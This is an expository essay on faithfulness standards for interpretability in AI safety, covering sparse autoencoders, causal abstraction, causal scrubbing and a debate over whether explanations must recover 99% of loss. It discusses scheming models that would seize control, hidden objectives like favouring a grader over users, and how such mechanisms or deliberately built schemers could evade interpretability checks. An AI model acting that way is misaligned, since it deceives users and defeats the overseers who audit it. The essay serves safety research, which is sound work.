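# How strict faithfulness standards should be for safety uses of interpretability

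## What it means for an explanation of a neural network to be faithful

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network turns its input into its output. A neural network is a program made of many simple numerical units. Its behaviour depends on a very large number of connection strengths, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the network produces the right outputs. Engineers choose this procedure without choosing what the network learns from it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that this matters for safety because methods based only on outputs work poorly against failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing some other goal.

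Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that anyone who has a neural network's weights already has a full causal account of it. But nobody can learn much from reading that account. A useful explanation has to be far shorter than the network, so it has to leave things out, and it may also get things wrong. The question for safety is how closely an explanation must match the network before it may be used as the basis for a decision such as whether to release a model.

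### Activations, circuits and sparse autoencoders

When a network processes an input, each of its units produces a number called an activation. The list of activations at one point in the network, often thousands of entries long, is its internal state at that point. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, the layers share a running list for each word or word fragment in the text. Components called attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, while other components transform the information at a single position. Each component adds its result to the running list, so researchers can split the final state into a sum of contributions and study what each one does.

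A single unit seldom corresponds to just one concept. It may respond strongly to several that seem unrelated, perhaps because networks represent more concepts in a layer than the layer has units. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns in the internal state that correlate with a concept and change the network's behaviour when someone strengthens or weakens them. These patterns are often directions in activation space.

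A common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate small network that rewrites an internal state as a few active features from a large dictionary. Its encoder turns the state h into a long list of feature strengths z, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder turns z back into an approximation ĥ of the original state. In the standard version, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

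where the left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error, ‖z‖₁ adds up the sizes of the feature strengths, and the constant λ sets how much accuracy the training will give up for a shorter list. What the features fail to reconstruct, h − ĥ, is the error term. As Geiger and colleagues note, that error never reaches zero in practice, so an explanation written in SAE features leaves part of the state undescribed.

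A circuit is a subset of a network's components or features, together with the connections that carry information between them, that researchers believe carries out one behaviour. One well-known circuit consists of two attention heads that together continue repeated patterns, so that if a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, the model predicts "B" next. Researchers usually support the claim that a circuit carries out a behaviour by ablation, which means disabling everything outside the proposed circuit and checking whether the behaviour survives. They define the behaviour beforehand with a dataset of prompts that call for it, and Barez and colleagues describe a circuit as successful if it recovers the model's performance on that dataset.

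### Faithful and merely plausible explanations

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches the internal causes of the network's behaviour. An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to a reader and fits the outputs the reader has seen. A plausible explanation can still describe a computation that the network never performs. Geiger and colleagues call such explanations "just-so" stories.

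An explanation can match a network's outputs without describing how the network computes them. LIME, a popular method, fits a simple model to a network's outputs near one input and presents that model as the explanation. Two networks with identical outputs but quite different internals would get the same explanation. That may be fine for some purposes, but the explanation gives no information about which internals the network has.

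An example adapted from *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), the AI safety organisation Redwood Research's method for testing explanations, illustrates the difference. Suppose two networks each receive two non-negative numbers and answer True if either number exceeds 3.

The threshold network has a unit A that gives a value near 1 when the first number exceeds 3 and near 0 otherwise. Unit B does the same for the second number. An output unit D gives a value near 1 if A or B is near 1.

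The maximum network instead computes the larger of the two numbers and compares it with 3. Its unit U holds the first number minus the second, or 0 if that is negative. V holds the second minus the first, or 0 if that is negative, and W holds the sum. Half of U + V + W always equals the larger number, a construction that Geiger and colleagues use for another purpose. On the input (5, 2), the units hold 3, 0 and 7, half their total is 5, and the answer is True.

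Both networks give the right answer on every input. The explanation "it compares each number with 3 and answers True if either comparison succeeds" is plausible for both networks but faithful only to the threshold network. Testing outputs cannot show which of the two a researcher has, so the researcher has to change something inside the network to find out.

### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

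Causal abstraction formalizes this idea as a relation between a network and a simpler causal model, which holds when the simpler model predicts what the network does under matching interventions on both. In the example, the simple model has a variable A′ for "the first number exceeds 3", a variable B′ for "the second number exceeds 3", and an output D′ that is True when A′ or B′ is True. The researcher also needs an alignment, which pairs each of these variables with a part of the network. For the threshold network, the natural alignment pairs A′ with A, B′ with B, and D′ with D.

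The main intervention in this literature is the interchange intervention, which replaces part of the network's internal state on one input (the base) with the corresponding state from another input (the source). Here is one worked by hand, with (2, 1) as the base and (8, 0) as the source.

In the simple model, A′ and B′ are both False on the base input, so the output is False. If we run the model on the base input again but set A′ to its value on the source input, which is True, the output becomes "True or False", so the prediction is True.

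Suppose A in the threshold network has the value 0.02 on the base input and 0.97 on the source input. We run the network on (2, 1), replace A's value with 0.97, leave B alone, and let D compute its value from what it now receives. D is near 1, which means True. This matches the prediction and is one piece of evidence that A plays the role of A′.

Geiger and colleagues state the general condition as an equation. Let τ be the translation from states of the network to states of the simple model; here τ turns values near 1 into True and values near 0 into False. Let ω translate the interventions, so that "overwrite A with 0.97" becomes "set A′ to True". Then for each intervention i under consideration,

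τ(state of the network after i) = state of the simple model after ω(i)

Intervening on the network and then translating the outcome into the simple model's terms must give the same result as translating the intervention and then carrying it out in the simple model. The simple model is an exact abstraction of the network if the two results match for every input and every intervention considered, and an approximate abstraction if they match only to within a stated error.

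One successful test is weak evidence for an explanation, as the maximum network shows when we pair A′ with U and repeat the test. On the base (2, 1), the three units hold 1, 0 and 3. On the source (8, 0), U holds 8. Overwriting U with 8 makes half the total 5.5, so the network answers True, as the simple model predicts, and the wrong explanation passes. With (5, 6) as the source, the simple model again predicts True because the first number exceeds 3. But U holds 0 on that input because the first number is the smaller one. Overwriting U with 0 makes half the total 1.5, so the network answers False.

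The test fails because U is 0 on both (2, 2) and (5, 6), but the first number exceeds 3 only in (5, 6). No rule could therefore translate U into A′. When one internal state would have to stand for two different values, the abstraction does not hold under that alignment. A failed test counts against the explanation and its alignment together, since the researcher may have picked the wrong part of the network. A plain-language introduction from Stanford AI Lab describes the number of possible alignments in a current model as astronomically large.

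Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of tested interchange interventions whose outcome the explanation predicts correctly. Suppose each number can only be 2 or 8, so that there are four inputs and sixteen ways to choose a base and a source. With A′ paired with U, the simple model predicts the maximum network's answer in thirteen of the sixteen cases, an IIA of about 81%. For the threshold network, it predicts all sixteen correctly. Yet both networks have perfect accuracy in the ordinary sense. This also happens outside toy examples. According to Stanford AI Lab, models can have perfect behavioural accuracy and imperfect IIA, which the lab considers a pressing problem wherever safety or fairness depends on the model following the intended procedure.

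Anyone can check all sixteen cases, but the number grows quickly. Geiger and colleagues built by hand a small network that receives two pairs of shapes and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning both matched or both unmatched. With three possible shapes in four positions, there are 81 inputs, 6,561 interventions that use a single source, and 531,441 that use two. They verified by computer that a simple algorithm predicts the network's state in every one. A language model has too many possible inputs to check them all, so researchers draw test cases from some population of inputs, called the evaluation distribution. The IIA they report is an average over those cases.

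### Causal scrubbing

While an interchange intervention usually tests one claim at a time, causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, tests a whole explanation at once. It makes every internal replacement that the explanation implies is harmless and measures how much of the network's performance remains. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier account by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, describes the method as randomly swapping activations for others that mean the same thing under the interpretation.

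The researcher must first write the explanation as a formal hypothesis with three parts. G is a graph of the network's actual computation. Researchers may redraw it in a convenient form, for example by splitting a sum into its terms, as long as it gives the same result on every input in the dataset. I is a graph of the interpretation, such as the simple model above. The correspondence c assigns each node of I to its own node of G, and wherever I has an arrow between two nodes, G must have one between their counterparts. The correspondence doesn't specify how to translate values between matched nodes.

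Redwood Research's version of the example adds a third number to the input and a third internal unit, C. The hypothesis is that neither matters. Each input comes with its correct answer, to measure the network's errors. The hypothesis allows two kinds of swap.

- A unit that corresponds to a node of the interpretation may take its value from any other input on which that node agrees. On (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) the first number exceeds 3 in both, so A may take its value from either. The same goes for D, since the answer is True for both inputs.
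- Anything that the hypothesis leaves out may take its value from any input at all. That covers C. It also covers the second and third numbers on their way into A, and the first and third on their way into B.

The algorithm begins at the output and works back towards the input, making as many of these swaps as the hypothesis allows. Suppose that it starts from (5, 6, 7), for which the correct answer is True. One possible run goes like this:

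| Unit | What the replacement must share | Input drawn at random |
|---|---|---|
| D | the answer is True, as on (5, 6, 7) | (8, 0, 4) |
| A | the first number exceeds 3, as on (8, 0, 4) | (6, 1, 9) |
| B | the second number does not exceed 3, as on (8, 0, 4) | (7, 2, 2) |
| C | nothing | (1, 5, 3) |

The procedure applies the same step recursively to each replacement. The requirement for A now comes from the input drawn for D, not the original input. Under the hypothesis, A depends only on the 6 in its own input, so its second and third numbers come from another random draw. B likewise keeps its 2 and receives a random first and third number. By the end, the network's input combines parts of five or six inputs, and nothing remains of the original 5, 6 and 7. If the hypothesis is right, A is still near 1, B is still near 0, and D still gives True.

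We can test the same hypothesis on the maximum network by pairing A′ with U and B′ with V, and treating W as unimportant. The swaps now replace the sum of the two numbers with the sum from an unrelated input, so the answer depends largely on chance and the scrubbed network does badly, as it should.

Redwood Research replaces a unit's value with one from another input, although setting it to zero would be simpler. Its reason is that calling a unit unimportant usually means that it carries no information relevant to the task, not that the network would work without it. Other parts of the network may rely on the unit's values staying in their normal range. A value from a random input stays in that range and breaks only the link with the current input. Setting the unit to zero, or to its average, can put the network in a state that never occurs in ordinary use, in which case the test also measures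 the resulting damage.

Causal scrubbing is a looser test than the equation for causal abstraction in one respect. Geiger and colleagues observe that scrubbing never intervenes on the simple model and uses it only to determine which inputs count as interchangeable. Redwood Research acknowledges that this checks a weaker claim than an interpretation usually involves. It offers the change in performance as a reasonable proxy for faithfulness, without guaranteeing that a hypothesis that passes is true.

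To report the result, researchers use the percentage of loss recovered. Loss is a measure of how wrong a network's predictions are, so lower is better. The score is

(shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − original loss)

The original loss is the intact network's loss, the scrubbed loss is the network's loss after all the swaps, and the shuffled loss is the intact network's loss when the correct answers are randomly paired with its outputs. If the original loss is 0.1, the shuffled loss 2.0 and the scrubbed loss 0.48, the score is (2.0 − 0.48) / (2.0 − 0.1), or 80%. A hypothesis scores 100% if it fully preserves the network's performance and 0% if it does no better than random pairing.

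The score compares average losses and can fall below zero or rise above 100%, so a score of 80% does not mean that four-fifths of the mechanism has been explained. A network that had lost all information about its input would still score above 0% if it guessed cautiously, because the zero point is the loss from pairing confident answers with random labels. The score works best for comparing hypotheses about the same behaviour on the same data. When Redwood Research applied it to two small transformers, none of the hypotheses it reported reached 100%.

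### Alignment audits

All these tests compare an explanation with the network it describes. In safety work, people often want an explanation for some further purpose. The clearest example is an alignment audit, in which auditors systematically investigate whether a model has undesired objectives. They worry most about hidden objectives, which are goals that shape a model's behaviour but that ordinary testing does not reveal.

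An assistant might learn to please whatever system grades its answers, even when this serves users worse. On most requests, the answer that pleases the grader also serves the user, so the assistant looks normal. An auditor might question the model, search its training data, or run an SAE over its internal states and look for features that become active when grading comes up. If one such feature led the auditor to a prompt on which the assistant plainly favours the grader over the user, that prompt would be good evidence on its own, even if the SAE had missed most of what goes on in the network. Few auditors would then care about the SAE's reconstruction error.

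An audit that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues note that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent. They list verifying absence among the jobs that most need mechanistic methods, along with detecting intentions that do not show in outputs and providing guarantees that hold beyond the inputs tested. For these jobs, the part of the network's computation or behaviour that an explanation leaves out matters a great deal, because it could contain an undesired objective. They also caution that mechanistic explanations are often incomplete.

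### What a strict standard could require

A standard may be strict in some respects and lax in others. One of these is how much error it allows. It might accept only an exact abstraction, or it might accept an approximate one within a set limit on error. The wrong account of the maximum network fails the exact standard on its first mismatch but passes an approximate standard with a threshold of 80%. Geiger and colleagues think that a graded notion of faithfulness is more useful in practice and that the right measure depends on the situation. They also allow that safety may require a perfectly faithful interpretation on some domains of input, while on others perfect faithfulness matters less.

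A standard also has to specify whether the explanation must cover every input the model may receive in use or only the inputs that belong to one chosen task. This choice can decide the result. If the maximum network is tested only on inputs whose second number is 8, the correct answer is always True, no interchange of U can change it, and the same wrong explanation scores 100%, even though the network has not changed. Research on circuits normally tests on a single task, because a circuit is defined by its task. Whether a high score on one task supports any conclusion about other tasks is a separate question.

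The explanation of the maximum network fails in three of sixteen cases, and a researcher can list them and see exactly what the network does in each. When the explanation is of a language model, the failures are scattered among more inputs than anyone could run, and the behaviour that matters for a safety decision may be very rare. The standard has to specify whether explaining most of the behaviour is enough, or whether someone must also put a limit on how badly the model could behave where the explanation does not apply.

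## The case for demanding near-complete explanations

Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, two of the researchers who developed causal scrubbing, think that explaining most of a model's behaviour is far from enough to answer the hardest safety questions. They argued this in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), a written dialogue with Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, and Oliver Habryka, who moderated. Mechanistic interpretability is the bottom-up branch of interpretability, in which researchers match small pieces of a network, such as circuits, to pieces of an algorithm that people can understand, then try to build up to an account of the whole network.

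Greenblatt thought an explanation should account for about 99% of a large model's performance, a figure based on what was described in the dialogue as napkin math. He still thought it was reasonable to put some resources into the research, but he considered existing explanations far too incomplete to support a claim like "this model is not deceiving us".

### How a dangerous mechanism can escape a good score

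Greenblatt and colleagues use "scheming" as another name for deceptive alignment. Suppose a scheming model would try to take control if it had a real opportunity. The reasoning behind this might run very rarely, since most requests, such as for a recipe or a translation, offer no such opportunity, and it might use only a small part of the network when it does run. Removing it would hardly change the average loss, because it would do little to help the model predict ordinary text. A researcher could therefore leave it out of an explanation and still report a high score. The sceptics feared that an explanation of 90% of performance would cover only things that had never been a safety concern.

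The 99% figure comes from comparing models. An explanation of GPT-4 is scored by how much it recovers of GPT-4's improvement in loss on web text over a trivial predictor, one that uses only how common each word is or which word tends to follow which. The sceptics estimated that an explanation recovering less than 98% leaves a model that performs like GPT-4's predecessor, GPT-3.5, though they said the numbers needed double-checking. If the baseline is instead a network with its outputs replaced by their average, even GPT-2 small, a far weaker model from 2019, gets most of the way to GPT-4. The abilities GPT-4 has and GPT-2 lacks, including any reasoning sophisticated enough to be dangerous, may therefore account for only the last few per cent of the improvement.

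Nanda called this a compelling point but didn't accept the 99% bar. He argued that much of the safety-relevant difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 comes from a few crucial places where only GPT-4 gets something right, rather than from GPT-4 being slightly better everywhere. If so, researchers could study those places and ignore the rest. One version of this idea uses coding problems like those in job interviews, which GPT-4 might solve half the time and GPT-3.5 a fifth of the time. An explanation good enough to reach 40% would have to contain something that the weaker model lacks. Greenblatt agreed that this would be impressive but doubted that anyone could do it, because solving such problems involves a great many parts of the model, which is also why 98% on web text is hard.

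He had a similar worry about explaining only the components that matter for safety. Researchers would need to explain those components almost completely, which he thought would be very hard without understanding the other components that feed into them.

### Why half the loss is much less than half the knowledge

Early in training, a language model's loss falls quickly as it learns common words and basic grammar. Later improvements are small and require far more compute. Greenblatt therefore prefers to measure an explanation by how much compute it would take to train a model to the same loss as the explanation gives.

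An invented example shows how far apart the two measures can be. Suppose a model's loss is 8 points above the lowest possible loss after one unit of training compute, and every tenfold increase in compute halves that gap. After a million units, the gap is 0.125 points. The table counts the reduction in loss between one unit and a million units as 100%.

| Share of the loss improvement recovered | Compute that gives the same loss | Share of the million units |
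|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 10 units | 0.001% |
| 90% | about 1,400 units | 0.14% |
| 99% | about 200,000 units | 20% |
| 99.95% | about 900,000 units | 90% |

Real models follow different curves, but they have the same diminishing returns. Greenblatt's target for ambitious success resembles the bottom row. He wants to understand nearly any randomly chosen part of a model well enough to account for 90% of what training put into it, and he expects this to require recovering well above 99% of the loss. A well-known explanation of curve-detecting units in an image network recovered about half the loss. Using the same reasoning, he guessed that it probably accounted for well under 10% of what the units had learned.

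Another example in the 2023 dialogue concerns induction heads, the attention heads that continue repeated patterns. The sceptics thought that replacing such a head with a short program that only continues repeated patterns might recover 10–20% of the loss the head accounts for. Yet they guessed that "it continues repeated patterns" might be less than 1% of an explanation of what the head does. Nanda at first found 1% far too low, and part of the disagreement was over which measure they were using. He didn't claim that these heads do only one thing, and he took them mainly as evidence that models have some structure people can understand.

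The compute measure strengthens the case for a strict standard because it makes a score of 90% look much less reassuring. But it doesn't show that the missing 10% is dangerous. Learning obscure facts also takes a lot of compute, and knowledge of such facts could make up most of what is missing.

### Whether 99% would be enough

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who commented on the dialogue, thought 99% a reasonable day-to-day heuristic but said that "many nines" might be necessary when a lot of information is involved. One reason is that small chances of error add up across many findings. If an argument about a model rests on 100 separate findings, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 37%. With 1,000 findings, it is below 0.01%. For all 1,000 to have a 99% chance of being right together, each would need to be about 99.999%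 reliable.

Wentworth's version of the standard is also easier to meet in one way, because it doesn't require a complete account of the mechanism straight away. He wants researchers to find a small set of variables that almost completely determines some other part of the network's state. They can then rule out everything else as an influence on that part, which is useful even if they don't yet know how the variables determine it. The finding has to be very precise, however, because whatever the variables don't determine could depend on anything.

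Nanda himself accepted a higher figure than Greenblatt's for enumerative safety, which he thought would need something like 99.9%. Some researchers hope to use this approach to list every feature in a model and check that none of them is deceptive, but he was pessimistic about it. Another participant doubted that there was a single threshold and thought a more complete explanation should count as stronger evidence that the model is safe.

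The sceptics did not think that evidence could get very strong. Even if researchers explained 100% of a model by turning it into an enormous program with understandable variables and steps, scheming might still arise from unforeseen interactions between the steps. A very cleanly organised program could avoid this problem, but they thought getting one was very unlikely. Even if the field went well, they did not expect its evidence to reduce the odds of deceptive alignment by more than a factor of ten, which would lower a 10% suspicion that a model was scheming to about 1%. A score of 99% is therefore a minimum for them, and reaching it would not prove that a model is safe. They thought it could be much easier to show that a model *is* deceptive, because a single good example of it trying to take over would be enough.

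Testing interpretability tools on models deliberately built to scheme might avoid the question of scores, but Greenblatt doubted that such a test could be fair. If the builders may use only simple methods, such as training on examples of scheming, the model's scheming may be much easier to detect than scheming that arises by itself. If they may use any method, they can design the model to defeat the tools, so the tools might miss it even if they would have caught a natural schemer.

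### What Redwood Research found when it tried

Greenblatt and Shlegeris had worked on producing faithful explanations before they became so demanding about them. Redwood Research tried causal scrubbing on a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced, meaning that every opening parenthesis has a matching closing one. The researchers believed the network ran two checks. One was whether the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of opening and closing ones. The other was whether the opening parentheses ever outnumber the closing ones when the string is read from the right.

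The researchers first claimed only that three particular attention heads pass the results of these checks to the output, and this claim recovered 93% of the loss. Adding an account of how two of the heads get the result of the first check lowered the score to 88%. Adding instead an account of how the third head gets the result of the second check lowered it to 84%, and all the claims together recovered 72%. The added detail introduced more errors, and the researchers concluded that their explanation was reasonably accurate but subtly incorrect in several ways.

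The 72% score is hard to interpret. With all the claims applied, the scrubbed network had a loss of 1.22 and classified 82% of the strings correctly. About 26% of the strings were balanced, so a rule that ignored its input and always gave a 26% chance of "balanced" would have had a loss of only 0.57. That rule would score about 87% on the same scale because its guesses are cautious, even though it would never identify a balanced string.

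The other test, described in *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, used a two-layer language model. It measured the model's loss on text where continuing a repeated pattern is likely to help. The loss was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the researchers fed the model's induction heads an unrelated text. They reported how much of this 0.053 gap each hypothesis recovered.

The standard account of an induction head makes three claims: what the head searches for depends only on the current word, it finds the right place because an earlier head has marked each word with the one before it, and what it copies depends only on the word it finds there. These claims recovered 51%, 79% and 90% of the gap when tested separately, but 35% when tested together.

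The researchers then relaxed the account step by step. They allowed for the average effect of the other heads in the first layer, which brought the score to 62%. Letting the induction heads search with the last three words instead of one raised it to 76%. They reached 91% by leaving several first-layer heads intact, but that version explained little of what those heads do. A more specific version, in which three of the heads behave almost as if they looked only at the current word, recovered 86%.

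This was a real improvement, and the researchers could see which of their changes had helped. But they tested only one well-studied behaviour in a tiny model, using text that favoured that behaviour, and the result still fell well short of 99%.

Shlegeris's view of the work changed over the following year. In a comment on Redwood Research's post a few months after it appeared, he wrote that his biggest regret was having thought he knew how to interpret the scores, when he was "pretty confused about this". He would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct if it had scored 95%. Given the actual scores, he thought it plausible that the explanations were good enough for alignment work, and also plausible that they were "so wrong as to be basically useless".

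By January 2024 he had become more pessimistic. He thought that nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model, and that interpretability research would not produce one. (Explanations of some toy networks, such as ones that do modular arithmetic, have held up well under similar tests.) He was glad that the negative results had led Redwood to abandon its interpretability work. He still considered causal scrubbing's measure of faithfulness the most reasonable one available, but measuring faithfulness no longer seemed very important to him, and he preferred to judge methods by their performance on practical tasks.

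### If nobody can meet the standard

The most serious objection to the 99% bar is that nobody has met it on a large model, and perhaps nobody can. Nanda's best example in 2023 was an explanation of one attention head in GPT-2 small. The head mostly stops the model from repeating words it would otherwise copy from earlier in the text. Keeping only this behaviour recovered 77% of the head's effect across all kinds of text, and a more specific account recovered 30–40%. Greenblatt estimated that a complete explanation of a model with a trillion weights would take 100 million words or more.

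Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, commented under the dialogue that with existing methods, a circuit that recovers 99% of the loss has to include such a large fraction of the model that it no longer simplifies anything. He suspected that models are this messy, in which case better methods won't help much. Wentworth suspected that the methods are primitive and wanted researchers to keep working on the unexplained part until they reached 99%. Shah answered that people had tried this and it was not enough, but neither had evidence that could settle the disagreement.

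A defender of the strict standard can reply that none of this makes an incomplete explanation safer to rely on. If a scheming mechanism could fit inside the unexplained 10% of a model, it could fit there whether or not anyone knows how to explain that part. Consistent with this, Shlegeris concluded that faithful explanations were out of reach and turned to other methods, rather than deciding that less faithful explanations would be enough.

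The reply is sound when someone wants to use an explanation to show that a model contains nothing dangerous, but it is a weaker reason to ignore every explanation that scores below 99%. A developer has to use whatever evidence is available to decide whether to release a model, and the other evidence has gaps too. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda does not expect current research to produce highly reliable ways of checking superintelligent systems, "with interpretability or otherwise". If he is right, applying the 99% bar to interpretability alone would exclude one imperfect source of evidence and leave the developer to decide based on other imperfect sources.

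Greenblatt and Shlegeris were both still linking to the dialogue in 2025. Nanda's hopes for complete explanations have fallen since the dialogue, though he did not adopt their standard. His team at Google DeepMind described its move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. He now aims for something much less complete. In a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he discussed the prospect of picking up 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time, with other techniques to fill the gaps. Others still want full understanding. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* reports progress towards simpler and more faithful circuits, and the Alignment Research Center is still looking for mechanistic explanations that could reveal misalignment.

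## The case for approximate explanations with a stated domain

Geiger and colleagues treat an explanation as a simplification of the network and faithfulness as a matter of degree, and they set no fixed threshold such as 99%. On this view, a claim about a network is sound if the researcher states which inputs and interventions it covers and how much error to expect. An explanation of how a model adds numbers doesn't have to cover how it writes poetry, provided nobody uses it to draw conclusions about poetry.

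### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

An exact abstraction either holds or fails, so an explanation that is wrong once in a million cases fails just like one that is always wrong. Geiger and colleagues want a number instead. To compute one, a researcher has to choose a measure of the distance between a prediction and what the network does, a weight for each intervention, and a way to combine the results. IIA is one such set of choices. The weights matter only when the results are combined. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) also points out that a probability distribution enters when someone averages the scores.

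In their own example, the detailed model adds two whole numbers, while the simple model can add only multiples of ten, so each number has to be rounded down first. For 12 and 25, the true sum is 37, which rounds down to 30, and the simple model also gives 10 + 20 = 30. For 17 and 25, the true sum rounds down to 40, but the simple model still gives 30. If all last digits are equally likely, 45 of the 100 possible pairs cause an error of 10, so the average error is 4.5. But it is more useful to say that the simple model gives the correct rounded sum whenever the last digits add up to less than ten, and is 10 too low otherwise.

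Leaving out detail can also improve an explanation. Geiger and colleagues borrow a case from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. If it pecks at a crimson target, "because the target was crimson" is more detailed than "because the target was red", but it wrongly suggests that the bird would have ignored a scarlet one. The coarser explanation is exactly right in this case, so the example supports leaving out detail but not tolerating error.

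### Noise and near-equal values

Two arguments for tolerating error come from Redwood Research's work on causal scrubbing. The developers score a hypothesis by average loss instead of using a stricter test, which would require the scrubbed network to reproduce the whole spread of the original's results. Their first argument is that some of a network's behaviour may be noise, and under the stricter test an explanation would have to account for what causes it. The second is that an untrained network with random weights also produces a spread of results, but does nothing interesting enough to explain.

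This is a good reason not to demand perfect agreement on everything, but it doesn't weaken Greenblatt's position, because his 99% already refers to average loss. Averages also hide differences that have nothing to do with noise. Suppose a network has learned to compute sin x, and researchers score it on data where the correct answer is always 0. An explanation that computes cos x has the same average squared error over a full cycle, although it disagrees with the network on nearly every input. Comparing outputs one input at a time would expose the mistake but would also reintroduce the noise.

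The other argument is that causal scrubbing is stricter about swaps than about scores. It allows two inputs to be swapped only if the hypothesis gives them exactly the same value, yet its developers were willing to accept hypotheses that scored below 100%. They called this "an inconsistency in our current approach". If a component tracks a continuous quantity, such as the share of opening parentheses in a string, the exact rule forbids the obvious test of swapping a string with a share of 0.50 for one with 0.51 and checking that little changes.

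Requiring exact equality can weaken the test. If no other input in the dataset has the same value, the only permitted replacement is the original input, and that part of the hypothesis passes untested. Redwood Research gives the example of a hypothesis about text with a particular first name at three fixed positions and a particular surname at three others. A huge collection of web text probably contains only one such passage.

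Its researchers experimented with a more general version, in which the hypothesis specifies how likely each swap is, but they hadn't settled how to combine two such hypotheses into one. In this version, the hypothesis must also include a tolerance for error, by stating how close two values must be to count as interchangeable.

### Learning from where an explanation fails

An all-or-nothing bar would have rejected the standard account of induction heads when it scored 35%, before anyone could refine it to score 86%. Redwood Research treats explanations as arguments that later arguments may overturn, unlike mathematical proofs. It also proposed letting an opponent add detail to a hypothesis wherever this would most change the scrubbed network's behaviour, to reveal mechanisms the hypothesis had missed.

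All of this is compatible with a strict standard for safety decisions. Greenblatt could agree that 35% is a useful stage of research and still refuse to release a model on the basis of 86%.

Failures can also show where an explanation holds. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) studied networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. For each variable in the explanation, the researchers took 1,000 examples and linked two of them if swapping the matching part of the network between them gave the predicted result in both directions. They then looked for the largest group in which every example was linked to every other. Within that group, the explanation of that variable made no errors on the swaps they tested.

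On the maximum network, the wrong explanation scored 81%, but the same search found that the largest group in which it is always right contains only two of the four inputs. There are three such pairs, and swapping U never changes the network's answer in any of them, so the explanation is reliable only where it predicts no change.

A stated domain is not worth much unless the explanation makes a substantial claim within it. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) describes a trade-off between an explanation's faithfulness and its strength. An explanation with no internal variables is trivially faithful, because it makes no claim about the network's internals. The paper's method combines explanations, using different variables for different inputs and none for inputs it cannot account for. It measures the combined explanation's strength by how many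 inputs are explained with at least some internal structure. In tests of GPT-2 small on arithmetic and logic tasks, combined explanations were stronger than the original ones at every level of faithfulness.

### What authors should report

If the limits are part of the claim, authors have to publish them. Barez and colleagues complain that existing work often reports results on hand-picked examples or narrow samples, and call for established reporting practices. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes that authors publish their interventions, ablation settings, thresholds, datasets and code so that an auditor can recompute the results. It also proposes tests designed to make an explanation fail. For example, if an explanation of a circuit still passes a test after someone randomises the network's weights, the test was not measuring anything about that network.

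Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, ask researchers who make causal claims to disclose their identification assumptions, the conditions under which an experiment shows that one particular mechanism causes the behaviour. Suppose researchers overwrite part of a network and its behaviour changes as they expected. This supports their proposed circuit only if the overwriting didn't activate another route that is normally idle. A high score can't rule that out, because both routes produce the expected change. In one case Lin and Liu discuss, researchers got the expected change by altering the direction they thought carried a feature, then got the same change by altering a direction at right angles to it.

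Lin and Liu's proposal follows a convention in econometrics. Authors would state in the abstract whether they make a causal claim and what strategy supports it. In the main text, they would list their assumptions, say what evidence would count against each, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed. Lin and Liu expect some authors to treat this as a formality, and want reviewers to watch for that.

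In an audit of ten papers on circuits, SAEs, causal abstraction and related methods, none had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. None included a test that could have falsified its assumptions. Five treated a measure such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without stating what else had to be true, and three more did so with caveats. The other two, which kept the measure separate from the causal claim, were both critiques of existing methods.

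Lin and Liu deliberately selected those ten papers, and one person coded them, so the counts can't show how common the problem is. A larger audit of 30 papers also found no sections dedicated to assumptions. It found 19 or 26 papers that substituted a score for a statement of assumptions, depending on how strictly the coders' disagreements were settled. But the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details. Abstracts would rarely mention a section on assumptions, so finding none is weak evidence that the papers lack them.

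Papers on causal abstraction did no better than others in these audits. The larger audit included three, and all three counted as substituting a score under the strict rule. Lin and Liu warn that a high IIA may reflect a spurious alignment found by the search procedure. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) adds that even a perfect IIA does not in general guarantee a causal abstraction, because the intermediate variables may still behave inconsistently. Researchers using existing methods also tend to choose which components to leave out without intervening on them to check that they have no effect. The stated domain therefore has to specify which parts of the network the explanation covers, as well as which inputs.

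In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue for a broader standard, under which a claim about a network's internals is useful for evaluating a model only if a test could prove it wrong, other researchers can reproduce it, and it predicts what the network will do in new conditions. Prediction is important because a deployed model will receive inputs that nobody tested. They rated four families of methods, including SAEs and probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a concept from a network's internal state. Based on the existing literature rather than a new experiment, they judged that none met all three requirements.

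### Recognising inputs outside the domain

A stated domain protects people only if someone can tell when an input in actual use falls outside it. In the addition example, the simple model's errors depend on the last digits, which rounding down removes. Someone who sees only 10 and 20 can't tell whether they came from 12 and 25, where the simple model is right, or from 17 and 25, where it is wrong.

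Lee and colleagues describe a similar problem with a translation model. In their hypothetical training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. One neuron makes the model use masculine wording in Spanish. "It detects doctors" and "it detects men" both describe the neuron perfectly on this data, but only the first means that the model infers gender from profession. No test within the domain can distinguish the two descriptions, because they differ only on sentences outside it, such as one about a female doctor. Redwood Research acknowledges that causal scrubbing also cannot distinguish features that are perfectly correlated in the dataset.

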